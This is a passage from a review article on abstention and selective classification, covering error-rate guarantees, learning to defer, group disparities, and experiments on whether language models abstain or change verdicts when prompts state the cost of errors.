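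If the procedure rarely finds a cut-off, the ones it does find may be unreliable. With the model Vicuna-13B on commonsense questions, it found a cut-off in only 14 of 100 splits, and in those 14 the average error rate on new questions was 5.5 percent, above the limit. The guarantee applies to all runs together, including those that return nothing, so the few runs that find a cut-off may have done so by chance. The experiments also gave every cut-off the full allowance for failure, which is looser than the version that Dong and Shinnou proved.

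The guarantee covers only the total error rate. In the running example, five errors in 100 decided items cost 5 if all are false alarms and 100 if all are misses. An operator with these costs could apply the procedure to the allowed items alone and set a separate limit on the share that are harmful.

### Why real systems fall short of a perfect ranking

Rabanser and Papernot showed that the gap between a real curve and the perfect one is at most the sum of five parts:

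| Part | Cause | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the outcome | The input does not settle the right answer, as with a threat that may be a joke | Repeated labels, if careless labelling is to blame |
| Limited model | The model is too simple to learn the best rule | A more capable model |
| Ranking error | Confidence does not track the chance of being right | A better confidence score |
| Sampling error | The operator has too few cases to set or measure the cut-off | More labelled cases |
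| Training flaws and shift | Training stopped short of the best solution, or the cases have changed | Better optimisation, or training that anticipates change |

The first part means that even an excellent system can look poor when compared with a perfect ranking, because a perfect ranking requires knowing in advance which verdicts would be wrong.

Calibration does little to reduce the ranking error. If rescaling the scores doesn't change their order, the classifier makes the same decisions at any coverage. On photographs in 100 categories, a standard rescaling method greatly improved calibration but barely changed the gap. Averaging five separately trained networks, which does reorder the cases, narrowed the gap the most. Calibration therefore helps a designer find the right point on the curve, but it doesn't improve the curve.

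The parts of this breakdown overlap, so it is more useful for diagnosis than as an exact account. For instance, a more capable model is often better at ranking its answers too. Rabanser and Papernot also note that their analysis assumes equal error costs and would need extending to cover unequal ones.

### A cut-off added afterwards or abstention learned in training

Abstention training teaches a model to say "I don't know", while an added cut-off withholds a model's less certain answers without changing the model. Comparing the two methods requires equal coverage, meaning that both answer the same share of questions. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that answers 5 percent of questions with 99 percent accuracy and another that answers 80 percent with 90 percent accuracy. The first makes fewer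 errors and the second gives more right answers, but this doesn't show which is better at choosing when to abstain, because the second might also be 99 percent accurate on the 5 percent of questions where it is most confident.

At equal coverage, a method can lower the risk only by giving better answers or by withholding more of the wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and must answer 70. If 24 of the 30 answers it withholds are wrong, 16 errors remain among the 70, for a risk of 23 percent. If training also corrects four more of those 70 answers than it spoils, 12 errors remain and the risk drops to 17 percent, even though the model is no better at abstaining.

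In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared confidence cut-offs with TruthRL, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and scores abstentions in between. They tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. Of the questions on which TruthRL abstained, the original model would have got 84.3 percent wrong. With a cut-off based on semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings of several sampled answers differ, the figure was 84.6 percent. With a cruder confidence score, based on the probability of the answer's words, it was only 59.5 percent. TruthRL's remaining advantage over semantic entropy came from better answers.

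They then trained the models for accuracy alone and added a probe, a small classifier that estimates from a model's internal activity whether its answer is right. At equal coverage, the probe method's average risk was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, and it was lower in 17 of 27 comparisons. The whole advantage came from the one reasoning model, where the difference was 5 points. On the other two models, TruthRL did very slightly better on average.

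The stronger argument for a cut-off is that the operator can adjust it. When Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining, coverage varied by less than five percentage points in eight of nine settings. Adding a cut-off to a model that already abstains only partly helps, because the cut-off can only withhold more answers. A probe also needs labelled answers and must be refitted whenever the model changes, and semantic entropy needs several answers to each question.

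These results agree with the earlier ones on trivia questions, where a separate selector beat reinforcement learning. Both studies tested fairly small models on recalled facts, so they don't show which method works better on tasks such as the logic puzzles, where training did teach models to abstain selectively.

### How much data a strict threshold demands

A stricter threshold can also make a rule harder to learn. In *Answer or Abstain*, Jiang (2026) calculates how many labelled examples a learner needs under the penalty scoring for a confidence threshold t. An abstention scores 1 point less than a right answer, and an error scores 1/(1 − t) points less. For an error, the difference is 2 points at a threshold of 50 percent, 10 at 90 percent, and 21 at the 20/21 threshold that follows from a cost ratio of 20.

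As the threshold t changes, a learner that never abstains needs a number of examples roughly proportional to 1/(1 − t) to keep the same average shortfall from a perfect score. Abstaining can't reduce that number when t is 50 percent or lower, because the likelier of two labels is right at least half the time. Above 50 percent, how much abstaining reduces it depends on the kind of rule being learned.

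Suppose the true rule flags everything above an unknown point on a scale. After some examples, the learner is unsure only about items between the highest known harmless one and the lowest known harmful one. It can abstain on those items, so a stricter threshold requires hardly any extra data.

When the rule flags everything between two unknown points, a narrow harmful range could lie between any two harmless examples, so a learner that must avoid errors would have to abstain almost everywhere. Abstaining then reduces the number of examples needed by at most a constant factor, and the learner needs roughly five times as many examples at a threshold of 90 percent as at 50 percent, and about ten times as many at 20/21. Jiang proves the same for rules that draw a box and for rules that draw a straight boundary in two or more dimensions.

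These are worst-case results for two-way classification, accurate up to constant factors. They assume error-free labels and a true rule of a known type, so they don't show how many examples an LLM would need. Harmful content probably resembles the second example more than the first, because new kinds of harm can appear among items that look innocuous.

### Learning to defer

The approaches so far are based only on how likely the classifier is to be wrong, but whether to refer a case should also depend on who receives it. In 2018, David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed "learning to defer", in which the system accounts for the human's accuracy and biases when deciding whether to pass a case on.

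Suppose two items each have a 10 percent probability of harm, and the human reviewer never flags a harmless item. Flagging either item has an expected cost of 0.9. The first is in a language the reviewer reads well, so the reviewer would miss only 5 percent of harmful items like it. Referring it has an expected cost of 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.6, so the classifier should refer it. The second is in a dialect the reviewer barely understands, and the reviewer would miss 60 percent of harmful items like it. Referring it has an expected cost of 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 20 = 1.7, so the classifier should flag it. At this probability, referral has a lower expected cost than flagging only if the reviewer misses fewer than one in five harmful items.

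Learning this difference requires records of human reviewers' past decisions and the true outcomes of those cases. The estimate has to be updated when the reviewers change.

A language model deciding whether to ask for help needs to judge both whether it needs help and whether the help would work. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to make only the first judgment. The models learned to choose between solving a problem and delegating it to a stronger system before attempting an answer. The researchers had each model try every problem five times and labelled the problem by how often the model succeeded. Because the labels don't reflect whether the stronger system can solve the problem, a model trained on them also delegates problems that neither can solve, which uses resources without any benefit.

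Training a model to judge its own ability can damage that ability. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned models to output only the label, the models kept an average of 34 percent of their original performance in mathematics and 20 percent in science. Reinforcement learning preserved performance and usually gave better judgements.

A model can also delegate about the right number of problems but pick the wrong ones. One fine-tuned model chose to solve 82.4 percent of the mathematics problems itself and could solve 81.8 percent, but only 79.0 percent of its choices about whether to delegate were right. If it had never delegated, it would have been right 81.8 percent of the time. The version trained with reinforcement learning made the right choice 87.8 percent of the time.

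### What happens to undecided cases

An undecided case still has an outcome. If a classifier refers a post for review and nobody reviews it, the post stays up, which has the same effect as allowing it. A system that abstains therefore needs a resolution policy, which specifies who or what settles the undecided cases, by when, and what happens to cases that aren't settled in time.

*From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut, 2026), published in October, compared several policies in a traffic simulation. Cars approaching a possible hazard received reports from other cars, some of which lied. Each car weighted a report by its freshness and by the sender's trustworthiness and distance from the hazard. Cars that could abstain waited for more reports until the evidence clearly favored one decision. These policies differed in what a car did if it was still unsure when it reached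 the hazard. For comparison, other cars had to decide as soon as they had a report. The last column of the table uses the running example's costs of 20 for a missed hazard and 1 for a needless detour.

| Policy | Missed hazards per 1,000 encounters | Needless detours per 1,000 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait; if still unsure, do nothing | 136.9 | 65.9 | 2,804 |
| Decide at once | 100.1 | 94.8 | 2,097 |
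| Wait; if still unsure, make a best guess | 96.1 | 81.0 | 2,003 |
| Wait; if still unsure, take the detour | 84.5 | 123.2 | 1,813 |

Doing nothing when unsure missed more hazards than forcing a decision. Waiting and then guessing reduced both kinds of error, because later decisions used more reports. Always taking the detour led to 11.6 fewer misses but 42.2 more detours than guessing, so it is the better policy if a missed hazard is more than about 3.6 times as bad as a detour.

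Waiting helps only when new evidence will arrive. In denser simulated traffic, cars received more reports and were seldom still unsure, so doing nothing caused far fewer extra misses. The simulation assumed perfect radio reception, and Abasıkeleş-Turgut designed the system being tested, so the benefit might be smaller on real roads.

The screening classifier needs a rule for referrals that nobody reviews in time. Its only remaining options are to flag or allow them, so the break-even threshold of 4.8 percent applies again. The system should flag items above that threshold and allow those below it.

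### Agents that can ask before acting

An AI agent that sends emails or deletes files can often resolve its doubt by asking the user. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, October 2026) tested ten models on 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction and a proposed action. A model could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. The scenarios included 48 matched pairs, with the two scenarios in each pair differing in one respect, such as whether the agent would move a file to the trash or delete it permanently.

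The models agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 51 to 73 percent of scenarios. Pochampally wrote a simple keyword rule after seeing the scenarios, and it agreed with the annotators more often than eight of the ten models did. But the rule's decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs, so high agreement doesn't show that a system responds to what matters.

Raising the stakes of a mistake reduced the share of cases in which the models acted by 0 to 65 percentage points, depending on the model. Some of the paired scenarios behind these figures also differed in ways other than stakes. In the pairs where only the stakes differed, the reduction was 12 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100 points for Claude Opus 4.8, though these two figures come from very few scenarios.

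All ten models asked less often when they did the task with tools than when they judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which agreed with the annotators more than any other model did, asked in 47.5 percent of its judgements but only 4.2 percent of its tool tasks. The tool tasks also left out the proposed action and any mention of permission, so the cause of the drop is unclear. Even so, an operator can't assume that a model will ask as often in practice as it does when judging proposed actions.

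Asking helps only if the reply can resolve the agent's uncertainty. When an agent asked a simple permission question and received a fixed "yes", it went ahead in 117 of 120 cases. When it asked about timing, the same reply led to action only a third of the time, since "yes" doesn't answer "now or later?" An agent should therefore state the choice clearly when it asks, and say what it will do with each answer.

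Written rules removed most of the difficulty. Pochampally gave three of the models explicit policies about when to ask, and they reached at least 97 percent balanced accuracy on synthetic cases with clear answers. The original scenarios were harder, and even human annotators agreed only moderately on whether the agent should act.

### Abstention can widen gaps between groups

Abstaining can raise a classifier's overall accuracy while lowering its accuracy for some groups. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found that abstention widened existing accuracy gaps between groups on five image and text datasets, and that accuracy for some groups fell as the classifier abstained more.

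Declining to decide can lower a classifier's accuracy on a group when the classifier is confidently wrong about that group, often because it relies on a cue that is misleading there. Suppose it is right about 90 percent of posts in a common dialect and 40 percent of posts in a rare one. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve and the classifier decides only the half of each group's posts it is most confident about, its accuracy rises to 99 percent on the common dialect and falls to 34 percent on the rare one. If nine posts in ten are in the common dialect, overall accuracy rises from 85 to about 92 percent, which hides the decline on the rare dialect.

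Jones and colleagues responded by training models to be about equally accurate on every group before any abstention. Abstaining then improved accuracy for all groups. In *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2021) instead aimed to make confidence scores equally reliable across groups, so that 80 percent means the same for the rare dialect as for the common one. They proved that under this condition abstention improves performance for every group.

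Both remedies normally require group labels during training, which many operators don't have. Both also concern the cases the classifier decides, but people whose cases it declines may face a delay. *Classification with Abstention but without Disparities* (Schreuder and Chzhen, 2021) presents a way to adjust an existing classifier so that it abstains at a rate the designer sets for each group. Equal abstention rates can still leave one group worse off if the humans who review its cases are slower or make more mistakes.

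## Do language models abstain more when told that errors are costly?

An operator who can't retrain a model or read its scores can still state the cost of an error in the prompt and let the model decide whether to answer. To follow such a prompt, the model has to find an answer, estimate the chance that it is right, and compare that chance with the threshold the costs imply. Since early 2025, several groups have tested whether models can do this, nearly always on factual questions with known answers. Most found that the stated cost changed how often models abstained far less than it should have, while the wording of the prompt often had a large effect.

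### Models that refuse a bad bet but answer a hard question

In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) gave six models from 2024 (two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) four-option multiple-choice questions and told them how many points they would get for a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal. Refusing always scored 0. In the riskiest setting of the main experiment, a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8, so a model should answer only if it is more than 8/9 (89 percent) sure. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, telling the models the scoring rule raised their average score only from −3.66 to −3.47 points per question, still far below the 0 they would have scored by refusing every question.

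They also tested a setting where deciding whether to answer takes no arithmetic. A right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so answering could only lower the score. The models refused just 6 to 42 percent of the questions. In the opposite setting, where a right answer earned a point and a wrong one carried no penalty, the models still refused some questions.

The same models did much better on a simple gamble, where they chose among four boxes and had no question to answer. With nothing to win and a point to lose, they refused 93 to 99 percent of the time. So they could weigh gains against losses, but mostly didn't when they also had to answer a question and judge their own confidence. Splitting the work into three separate prompts (answer, estimate confidence, decide) raised the average GPQA score at the penalty of 8 from −3.47 to −1.31, while asking for the same three steps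 in a single prompt left it at −3.43. Separate prompts are only a partial fix, since −1.31 is still much worse than refusing every question, and using them slightly lowered scores where the penalty for errors was low.

The weak effect of stated penalties agrees with the test of 11 models that led Mohamadi and colleagues to turn from prompting to training.

### Penalties from 0.1 to 100

In January 2026, Wang and colleagues tested a much wider range of penalties with RiskEval. Ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, could answer or abstain under penalties from 0.1 to 100 points, which correspond to confidence thresholds from 9 to 99 percent. The questions came from grade-school mathematics, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. Abstention stayed nearly flat as the penalty rose. The models' reported confidence also stayed flat,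 so they were not becoming surer of their answers.

The reported confidence was often below the threshold for answering. At penalties of 10 or more, where the threshold is at least 91 percent, GPT-5 nano reported an average confidence of 51 percent on Humanity's Last Exam. Only 19 percent of its decisions matched what the rule required at its reported confidence. Adding an instruction to use the reported confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

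Wang and colleagues then used ordinary code, rather than the models, to decide when to abstain. The code compared each confidence a model reported with the threshold and withheld the answer if the confidence was lower. The table gives some results on Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 or more. The scores adjust for the size of the penalty, so abstaining on every question scores 0 and getting every question wrong scores close to −1.

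| Model | Average reported confidence | Decisions that match the rule | Score when the model decides | Score when code decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 91% | 15% | −0.85 | −0.17 |

The code raised the scores of all ten models by between 0.31 and 0.69, but none rose above 0, so abstaining on every question would still have been better. A threshold in code corrects the decision about whether to answer, but it doesn't improve the model's confidence estimates, which were very bad on this exam. For example, GPT-4.1 mini's calibration error was 84 percentage points.

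### Larger models respond, but not enough

Kalai and colleagues found a stronger response in four of the most capable models of 2025. They asked each model 4,326 short factual questions, with a line stating how much credit it would get for abstaining. All four abstained more at higher thresholds. The table shows their scores per question in the penalty form, where abstaining earns 0.

| Model | Scoring not stated, penalty 1 | Threshold 50% stated, penalty 1 | Threshold 75% stated, penalty 3 | Threshold 90% stated, penalty 9 |
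|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

At a threshold of 50 percent, every model scored higher when told the scoring rule than when not told. At 75 and 90 percent, all four models would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. The best score at 90 percent was −1.01, from Claude Opus 4.5. At that threshold one error cancels out nine right answers, so the score means that the model answered at least 11 percent of all the questions wrong.

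The models had information about their own uncertainty that they weren't using. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer twice, compare its answers, and abstain if they disagreed. This raised all four models' scores at every penalty.

Two later models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash, didn't refuse more often in the UtilityBench fields where errors are more serious. But the benchmark's prompt stated no penalty, so the result doesn't show how the models would respond to one.

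### Stating the threshold directly

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models a confidence threshold instead of payoffs. They gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model and Qwen 80B 1,000 multiple-choice questions each, with instructions to answer only if more than T percent confident and otherwise to ask an all-knowing "oracle" model for advice. T ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of ten.

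Abstention rose with T, though not where it should have. For GPT-4o, Kumaran and colleagues estimated the stated threshold at which the model was equally likely to answer and to abstain, given its confidence when it had no option to abstain. In percent, it comes to about

T = 1.8 × confidence − 98.

A model that followed the instruction would switch from answering to abstaining when the stated threshold rose above its confidence. When GPT-4o was 80 percent confident, it already abstained half the time at a threshold of 46 percent, and when it was 60 percent confident, it abstained half the time at a threshold of 10 percent. At the 10 percent threshold, it abstained on 47 percent of all questions. Abstention also rose very gradually with the threshold. At a fixed level of confidence, the fitted curve rises from 20 to 80 percent abstention over an 86-point increase in the threshold.

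Some of this extra abstention may come from the offer of an oracle, which promises the user a right answer, while "I don't know" would give them none. The wording of the prompt also mattered. With the wording that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5 percent of questions at every threshold below 80 percent. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases, and for Gemma's main run they picked the one that produced the most abstention at T = 100. They had also left out a Llama model that abstained on only 4 percent of questions in an earlier phase. Their result therefore shows that some large models can respond to a stated threshold under a suitable prompt, but not that models generally do.

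### Permission to say "I don't know"

Telling a model that it may abstain can have a larger effect than telling it the penalty for errors. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several prompts on GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama-3-8B with questions about obscure facts. After each abstention they asked the model for its best guess, which let them count the right answers it had withheld.

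The simplest prompt was an instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain. With it, Gemini answered 70 percent of the questions, GPT-5 mini 29 percent, and Llama 0.2 percent. GPT-5 mini abstained on 88 percent of the questions it would otherwise have got wrong, but also on 53 percent of those it would have got right.

In their own prompt, Zong and colleagues asked for a confidence figure and listed five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. They also said that a right answer would score 1 point, a wrong one −1 and abstaining 0.4, which makes answering worthwhile only above 70 percent confidence. With this prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56 percent of the questions. It withheld 64 percent of its wrong answers and only 19 percent of its right ones, a much better tradeoff for most purposes.

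Of the parts of the prompt that were varied, the reward for abstaining had the strongest effect on which questions the models answered. For GPT-5 mini, however, code that ranked the answers by reported confidence and withheld the same number did slightly better than the full prompt. With the code, 32 percent of the answers shown were wrong, compared with 36 percent with the prompt. Averaged over the three models, though, the prompt separated wrong answers from right ones better than the code did.

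### The reply format matters more than the threshold

If a prompt both offers abstention and states a high threshold, either could cause a rise in abstention. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) varied the two separately. Its main test compared the prompts on 500 trivia questions, using 12 checkpoints (saved versions) of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models were OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, each tested at three stages of training after pretraining.

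The basic prompt, which uses Kalai and colleagues' wording, tells the model to abstain if its probability of being correct is below the threshold and states the credit for abstaining. The other version adds one line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the percentage of questions on which the models abstained. In the first column, the prompt states no rule.

| Models and prompt | No rule | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
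|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 checkpoints, basic prompt | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 |
| 12 checkpoints, added line | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| Qwen3-14B, added line | 42 | 63 | 66 | 66 |
| Mistral-7B, added line | 30 | 50 | 49 | 50 |
| Phi-4 (14B), added line | 18 | 38 | 40 | 41 |

At a threshold of 75 percent, the added line raised abstention from 20 to 91 percent. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent reduced abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same increase reduced abstention by 5.5 points, although a higher threshold should lead to more abstention.

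The flat result for the 12 checkpoints could be a ceiling effect, since abstention had little room to rise from 93 percent. That is less likely given the results for four other models, which abstained on 38 to 66 percent of questions with the added line. The higher threshold raised their abstention by at most 3.4 points.

A model could also abstain at every threshold without breaking the rule if it assigned nearly all of its answers less than a 50 percent chance of being right. Its confidence would then be far too low, since Moon's calibrated estimates put 46 percent of the answers above the 50 percent threshold. Low confidence also can't explain some decisions under the basic prompt, where models answered questions at a high threshold that they had declined at a lower one.

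Moon then held the threshold at 75 percent and changed only the wording. For comparison, the table also includes an instruction that mentions no threshold.

| Instruction | Abstention |
|---|---|
| Basic rule, after a request to keep the reply to a few words | 9% |
| Answer only if more than 75% sure, otherwise abstain | 10% |
| Basic rule | 20% |
| Right answer +1, wrong answer −3, "I don't know" 0 | 24% |
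| Reply "I don't know" if below 75%; points of 1, 0.75 and 0 | 35% |
| Say "I don't know" if you don't know (no threshold) | 55% |
| Basic rule with the "I abstain" line | 91% |

Six of these instructions imply the same threshold, yet abstention under them ranges from 9 to 91 percent. The instruction that doesn't mention cost produced more abstention than five of the six that do. The "I abstain" line both names a reply and restricts the format, and Moon can't fully separate the effects of the two. But the request for a short reply, which also restricts the format, lowered abstention.

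The 20 percent figure for the basic rule probably overstates how often the models deliberately abstained, because an LLM grader could count a reply as an abstention even if the reply didn't explicitly abstain. Nearly all the abstentions counted for OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 under the basic rule were of this kind.

Moon suggests that these results and I-CALM's can both hold if models respond to whether a prompt rewards abstention but largely ignore the size of the reward. The results may seem to contradict each other because the threshold in Kalai and colleagues' wording is itself the reward for abstaining.

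### Applying the threshold in code on the same questions

Moon also had code decide whether to answer, instead of leaving that decision to the 12 checkpoints. Each model first gave its best guess. Moon then showed it the question and the guess in a fresh conversation, asked whether the guess was correct, and recorded the probability that the model assigned to "true". Moon corrected these probabilities using the known outcomes of other questions in the same set, and the code showed the guess only if its corrected probability exceeded the threshold.

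The table compares this method with the prompt that includes the "I abstain" line. A right answer earns 1 and abstaining earns the threshold. The gain is how far the average score exceeds the score from always abstaining. It is roughly the share of questions answered times the amount by which accuracy exceeds the threshold.

| Threshold | Questions answered (prompt / code) | Right among answers (prompt / code) | Gain (prompt / code) | Gain with a perfect choice of questions |
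|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% / 46% | 82% / 71% | 0.025 / 0.092 | 0.237 |
| 75% | 9% / 17% | 84% / 82% | 0.008 / 0.012 | 0.119 |
| 90% | 8% / 4% | 81% / 89% | −0.005 / 0.001 | 0.047 |

The code answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, which is bound to happen when the scores are fixed. It clearly outscored the other method only at 50 percent. At 75 percent, the difference was small enough to be due to chance, and at 90 percent neither method did much better or worse than abstaining on every question.

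The code's gain at 50 percent probably came from answering more questions rather than from picking better ones. When Moon let it answer only as many questions as the prompted models had, its accuracy was not clearly higher. The code also needed the correction step, because with uncorrected probabilities it scored worse than always abstaining at a threshold of 75 percent. The correction requires labelled questions of the right kind, since the code sometimes did worse than the prompt when Moon took the correction from a different question set.

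### Why the stated cost has so little effect

Models lose many of the points because they misjudge how likely they are to be right. An overconfident model can follow the rule and still answer too often. Nine of Moon's 12 checkpoints reported at least 90 percent confidence in 84 percent or more of their answers.

But the models do have usable information about their own errors. Moon's checkpoints assigned a higher probability to "true" for right answers than for wrong ones between 66 and 83 percent of the time, where chance would give 50 percent. GPT-5 nano still mostly answered when the threshold was above 90 percent, and overconfidence can't explain this, because its average reported confidence was 51 percent.

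Confidence also affects whether some models abstain. Kumaran and colleagues identified patterns of internal activity in Gemma 3 that accompanied high and low confidence, then added these patterns while the model ran. The model abstained 66.5 percent of the time under the strongest push toward low confidence and 7.0 percent under the strongest push toward high confidence. The prompt urged caution but stated no threshold.

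A model's reported confidence may partly express how ready it is to stand by its answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and rate their confidence before they were told that they could withdraw the answer. In nearly every test of four non-reasoning models, the rating predicted withdrawal better than it predicted whether the answer was right, and a similar pattern held for four reasoning models. This is compatible with RiskEval, because a model can withhold the answers it is least confident about and still use the same cut-off whatever the penalty. Operators also have reason to check reported confidence against outcomes before they put a threshold on it.

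A failure to apply the threshold explains the flat curves better. The models that Wu and colleagues tested handled the gamble well on its own, but not when they also had to answer a question. Using separate prompts restored some of that ability. Moon found something similar in small open models, whose choices barely followed the threshold even when the prompt gave the probability that their answer was right. Reasoning before answering may not solve the problem. A reasoning version of OLMo 3 abstained on 35 percent of questions at a threshold of 75 percent and 38 percent at 90 percent, although with only 100 questions, a real effect could have gone undetected.

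Wang and colleagues favour a third explanation, that models have a learned tendency to answer. Kalai and colleagues attribute this tendency to benchmarks that reward guessing. The explanation fits the low abstention in RiskEval, but not the 91 percent abstention in Moon's test or the behaviour of Llama-3-8B, which stopped answering almost entirely after one sentence permitting it to abstain. For small models, it seems that the wording of the prompt sets the rate of abstention, which may be very low or very high, and that the stated number hardly changes it. Moon trained one such model to follow the number, with only partial success.

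This account is best supported for open models with up to 32 billion parameters. RiskEval reports the same flat response in several commercial models, mostly the smaller and cheaper ones in their families. Moon gave the final versions of the four small models 200 questions similar to those Kalai and colleagues gave four frontier models. Both groups scored worse than they would have by always abstaining at thresholds of 75 and 90 percent. The frontier models abstained more at the higher threshold, so they were responding to the number, but none of the small models abstained detectably more. The frontier models' negative scores could mean that they overestimated their chance of being right or that they raised their cut-off for answering too little, and the published scores don't separate the two.

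## Do language models change a yes-or-no verdict when told which error is worse?

In the abstention experiments, a model could always answer "I don't know", but a screening classifier without a referral option has to flag or allow every item. An operator who tells the classifier how bad each kind of error is expects its threshold for flagging to change.

Researchers can't infer a model's probability threshold from its verdicts alone. A model that flags 30 percent of items may be assigning low probabilities and using a low threshold, or assigning high probabilities and using a high one. The more informative experiments therefore collect the model's probability estimates as well as its verdicts.

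### One decision in three wordings

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave nine models the same decisions in three forms. In one task, the model decided whether to screen a patient for chronic kidney disease. For a threshold of 10 percent, the three forms were:

| Form | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Target probability | Screen if the probability of kidney disease is at least 10 percent |
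| Error costs | Failing to screen a sick patient costs 9 times as much as screening a healthy one |
| Bet | Gain 9 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 point if not; declining pays nothing |

The bet is worth taking when 9p > 1 − p, which means p is above 10 percent. The error costs lead to the same inequality. Smolin and Wilder also used ratios of 2, 4 and 19, which correspond to thresholds of 33.3, 20 and 5 percent. The model has to derive the threshold in every form except the first, which gives it directly.

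The other tasks were about Werewolf, a party game in which players try to identify a hidden enemy, and about the results of social science experiments. Each task had 500 cases, with 16 prompts per case: four thresholds in each of the three forms, one decision with no stated threshold, and three questions about likelihood, including a request for a numerical probability. Models were instructed to reason before answering.

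To find the threshold a model was using, Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single degree of belief between 0 and 1 lay behind all 16 answers to a case. They estimated this belief from the answers and fixed its scale so that it matched the model's numerical probability on average. For each prompt, they then fitted a curve:

log-odds of acting = a + b × log-odds of belief

The threshold in use is the belief at which the model is equally likely to act or not, which has log-odds of −a/b. If a is 4.4 and b is 2, the threshold has log-odds of −2.2, or a belief of 10 percent. This model would act 84 percent of the time at a belief of 20 percent and 18 percent of the time at a belief of 5 percent. With a larger b, the probability of acting would rise more steeply around the threshold.

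Smolin and Wilder plotted these thresholds for three models. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest, came closest to the instructed values, followed by Qwen3 32B and then Gemma 3 4B. The weaker models' thresholds depended on the form of the question and were often higher when it was posed as a bet. Smolin and Wilder point out that risk aversion could justify some extra reluctance to bet, so not every difference between the forms is a mistake.

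The strongest models probably did best because they combined belief and threshold in the same way whatever the wording. Smolin and Wilder fitted their curve to two of the forms and used it to predict decisions in the third. The predictions ranked the most capable models' decisions almost perfectly but did much worse for weaker models. The weaker models' decisions still varied with a common belief, but the level of belief at which they acted depended on the wording. The comparison can't show what produces the improvement, because the models differ in size, training and developer.

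All the stated ratios made misses worse than false alarms. In the error-cost form, a model could therefore improve somewhat just by becoming more likely to act whenever the prompt contained a large number. Ruling this out requires prompts that attach the large number to false alarms instead.

### Reacting to the number instead of the error

*Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four open models released in 2024. The models read the records of 768 women from a public diabetes dataset and classified each woman's risk of developing the disease with one word, HIGH or LOW. The prompts stated eleven cost ratios, from a miss costing 20 times as much as a false alarm to the reverse. Each ratio appeared in three phrasings. The original used the term "false negative", paraphrase A compared missing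 a patient with flagging a healthy one, and paraphrase B compared a missed diagnosis with an unnecessary alert.

One-word answers don't show small changes, so Liu and colleagues measured the log-odds of HIGH against LOW. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the average change in these log-odds when a miss went from twice to 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and it should be positive. The second is the change when a false alarm went from twice to 20 times as bad as a miss, and it should be negative.

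| Model | Original | Paraphrase A | Paraphrase B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.71 / −0.24 | +0.18 / +0.04 | −0.14 / −0.22 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | +0.46 / −0.67 | +0.15 / +0.26 | −1.45 / +0.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.07 / +0.12 | +0.33 / +0.22 | +0.14 / +0.12 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +0.27 / +0.27 | +0.12 / +0.04 | −0.42 / −0.51 |

Only 2 of the 12 model-phrasing pairs moved correctly in both directions, and both were larger models with the original phrasing. With that phrasing, Qwen-2.5-7B moved 0.27 toward HIGH whichever error was described as worse, so it was responding to the size of the number and not to the error it described. Under paraphrase B, Qwen-2.5-32B cut the odds of HIGH to about a quarter when told that misses were worse. Its answers moved in the right direction for only 2 of the 768 patients.

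The count of two depends somewhat on which ratios are compared. When Liu and colleagues compared ratios of 10 and 2 instead of 20 and 2, four pairs moved the right way on average, because Llama-3.1-70B did so under all three phrasings. The tests also checked only the direction and order of the changes, so a pair could pass even if its changes were too small.

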